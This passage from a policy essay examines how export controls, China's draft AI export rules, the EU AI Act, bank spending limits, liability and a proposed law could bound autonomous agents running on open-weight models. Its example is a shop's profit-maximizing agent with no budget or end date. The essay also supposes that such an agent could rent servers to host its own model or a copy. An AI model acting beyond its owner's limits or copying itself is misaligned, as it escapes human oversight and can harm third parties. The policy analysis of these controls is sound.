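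Chips are physical goods that a few companies make, so they are easier to control than files. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that American limits on chip exports have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around the limits. The further Chinese companies lag behind, the more time defenders have. But the same limits may encourage Chinese companies to publish their models. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to serve many users while training the next model. If they publish the weights, other companies can serve users instead.

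Restrictions on American models can also help promote open ones. Lawfare reports that Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2's borderless access the day after the June order, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. Lawfare treats both as responses to US policy. The order may have prompted the marketing, but it probably didn't cause the releases, because neither Z.ai nor the city could have built a model in a day or two.

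Export controls can delay the next open model, but they can't limit an agent already running on downloaded weights. Export officials don't deal with the agent's owner, who can rent a server already in the right country. The controls also provide no practical way to make an agent stop on a certain date.

### China's draft export rules

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so China's government has more power than any other to stop the next one from becoming public. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports, including technologies for large models, agents and computing clusters (商务部, 2026). The ministry took comments until 15 November, but it has required exporters to register certain transfers since the day of the notice. Exporters must name the foreign recipient and the technology's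 intended use.

That requirement resembles vetting, but it doesn't apply to someone who downloads public weights. According to the ministry's explanation, which the financial news site 金融界 published in full (*商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026), the controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, or access to a restricted model through an API, app or website. Companies that want to publish AI technology as open source would get an automatic licence almost as soon as they applied.

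The rules would therefore not affect the shop owner's copy of GLM-5.2 or hosted access to GLM-5.3, but they could affect later models. The draft would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, one of GLM-5.3's main strengths, and prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI. In its answers, the ministry doesn't explain whether a general model that can write such code would count as prohibited. If it did, an automatic licence for open-source releases would be of little use to the model's developer.

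Observers disagree about where Beijing is heading. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, wrote in October that the draft signalled a potential shift away from China's "longtime embrace of open-weight models". CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) had already described the conflict between openness and security in July. It cited a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, going as far as barring public release.

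Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected a graded system in which developers could publish basic models freely, the government would review the most advanced ones before release, and the most sensitive would stay in China. Webster thought in August that Beijing hadn't yet decided. The government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it evidently found their risks acceptable. Webster thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change this, but doubted that fear of dissidents would, because the authorities already watch China's internet closely.

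The October draft fits Webster's account best. Automatic licences would let open releases continue, but they would also give the government a procedure it could tighten later. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft, so the new registration rule hadn't stopped leading models from being released. The ministry appears not to have issued a final list by early December.

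### European and American law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for developers and deployers. According to Longterm Wiki's *Open vs Closed Source AI*, it exempts open models that don't pose a "systemic risk", with a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations during training. The exemption covers only some of a developer's duties. Above the threshold, the developer has to assess and reduce serious risks even if it publishes the weights.

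A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion parameters at a time, so a model of that kind would cross the threshold after training on roughly 42 trillion tokens. The threshold measures training computation rather than ability, so developers who train more efficiently can build a better model without crossing it. The duties also concern the model itself, so a developer could meet them all without knowing that the shop's agent existed.

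The Act's rules for deployers concentrate on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The rules, which the EU is phasing in, require deployers to arrange human oversight and keep records. They apply to self-hosted models too, so an agent that screened job applicants would need a person able to step in whether it ran on Claude or on downloaded weights. These duties come closer to bounded operation than anything in a model licence. But they depend on what the agent is used for, and an agent that sells mugs without a budget or an end date would probably fall outside them.

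American law provides fewer ways to set limits. Cheung and Wang refer to "the absence of any U.S. legal tools for regulating published weights". In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting such weights. MacCarthy's proposal to extend the US government's AI risk review to open-weight models would fill part of the gap. However, the review would mostly influence American developers, whose best open models trail the best Chinese ones. A deployer refused by an AI provider could therefore still download a Chinese model better than any the review had delayed.

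Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that governments from Brussels to Beijing are promoting open AI while leaving its risks largely unaddressed. This support makes a strict rule on publishing weights less likely, but governments could still regulate deployers, for example by requiring them to give their agents a budget.

### Banks, accounts and liability

An agent has to deal with other people to do any business, however it gets its model. The shop's agent needs a bank to pay suppliers, a marketplace or website to sell the mugs, and a delivery company to send them. Each has an account in the owner's name, so it knows whom to contact and can stop serving the shop.

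A spending limit at the bank is the most dependable of these checks, and it can also keep an agent from hosting its own model. An agent with a monthly limit of $10,000 couldn't rent a server large enough to run GLM-5.2, for itself or for a copy, though it could still afford hosted access.

But a bank normally sets a limit because its customer asks for one or because it fears a loss. A profitable shop that pays its bills gives the bank no reason to interfere. The owner can also raise the limit, open an account at another bank or let the agent use cryptocurrency. An account in the owner's name shows who is responsible for a payment but doesn't show whether a person approved it.

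Liability usually applies only after something has gone wrong, but the prospect of it can persuade an owner to set limits. Suppose the shop earns an extra $1,000 a month by leaving its agent without a budget, but the agent then has a 2% chance each month of doing $100,000 of harm to other people. The expected harm is $2,000 a month, more than the extra earnings, so the agent should have a budget. If victims recover their losses only 30% of the time, the owner expects to pay $600 a month and still comes out ahead without one. At 60%, the expected payment rises to $1,200, and the owner does better by setting a budget that prevents the harm.

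The threat works badly against people who have little to lose. If the shop is worth only $20,000 and the owner can't be made to pay more than that, the owner's expected cost is at most $400 a month, even if victims always win. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would have to charge at least $2,000 a month to cover the agent without a budget, and would presumably charge much less if the owner set one.

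Courts also have to decide who was responsible. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion from China's highest court that applies a fault-based standard to AI that exists only as software. A victim must show that the provider was at fault as well as that harm occurred. The standard is stricter for robots. Official commentary on the opinion adds that the more autonomous the AI is, the greater the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users.

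That approach suits a closed model better than a self-hosted one. The provider of a closed model can watch an autonomous agent and stop it, so a court can reasonably expect more of the provider as the agent becomes more independent. When the shop's owner runs downloaded weights, no separate provider can be held responsible. If the court expected less of the owner because the agent was autonomous, the person with the most control would have less reason to use that control. A court could instead treat the missing budget as the owner's fault. After a few such rulings, careful owners would probably start setting limits, but the first victims would already have been harmed.

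Someone also has to connect the harm to the owner. Researchers are working on ways to mark a model's weights so that investigators can recognise them later, but Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes, such as compressing or fine-tuning the model, can make current marks undetectable. Even a durable mark would identify only the model. When a model has been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times, as GLM-5.3 has, investigators would learn more about the owner from a bank account or a server bill.

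### How a law could require limits

A legislature could require anyone who lets an agent spend money to set a budget and an end date, and to name a person who can stop the agent. Companies already have narrower rules. Anthropic requires hard limits on agents that control dangerous machinery, and OpenAI requires users of its own autonomous agents to set appropriate limits. A law would also cover deployers who have no contract with either company.

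The law would be easiest to enforce if other companies could apply the limits automatically. A bank could cap an agent's payment card, an inference host could cap its monthly tokens, and a cloud company could end the rental unless the owner renewed it. None of them would have to judge whether maximizing profit was an acceptable goal. The shop's agent could keep that goal but would need its owner's approval for each month's money and computing power.

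Such a law would burden a lot of harmless software. Many businesses already let programs reorder stock or buy advertising with no end date, and would gain little from approving each program every month. Lawmakers could exempt agents that spend less than, say, $5,000 a month. An owner might split one large agent into several small ones, so the limit would have to apply to the total spending of all the owner's agents.

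Criminals would ignore the law, and it would be hard to enforce against an owner who had bought the hardware and paid in cryptocurrency. The law would probably work best on honest firms and careless users, who have bank accounts, mostly rent their computing power and don't want trouble with the authorities. Even they could approve each renewal without checking what the agent had been doing.
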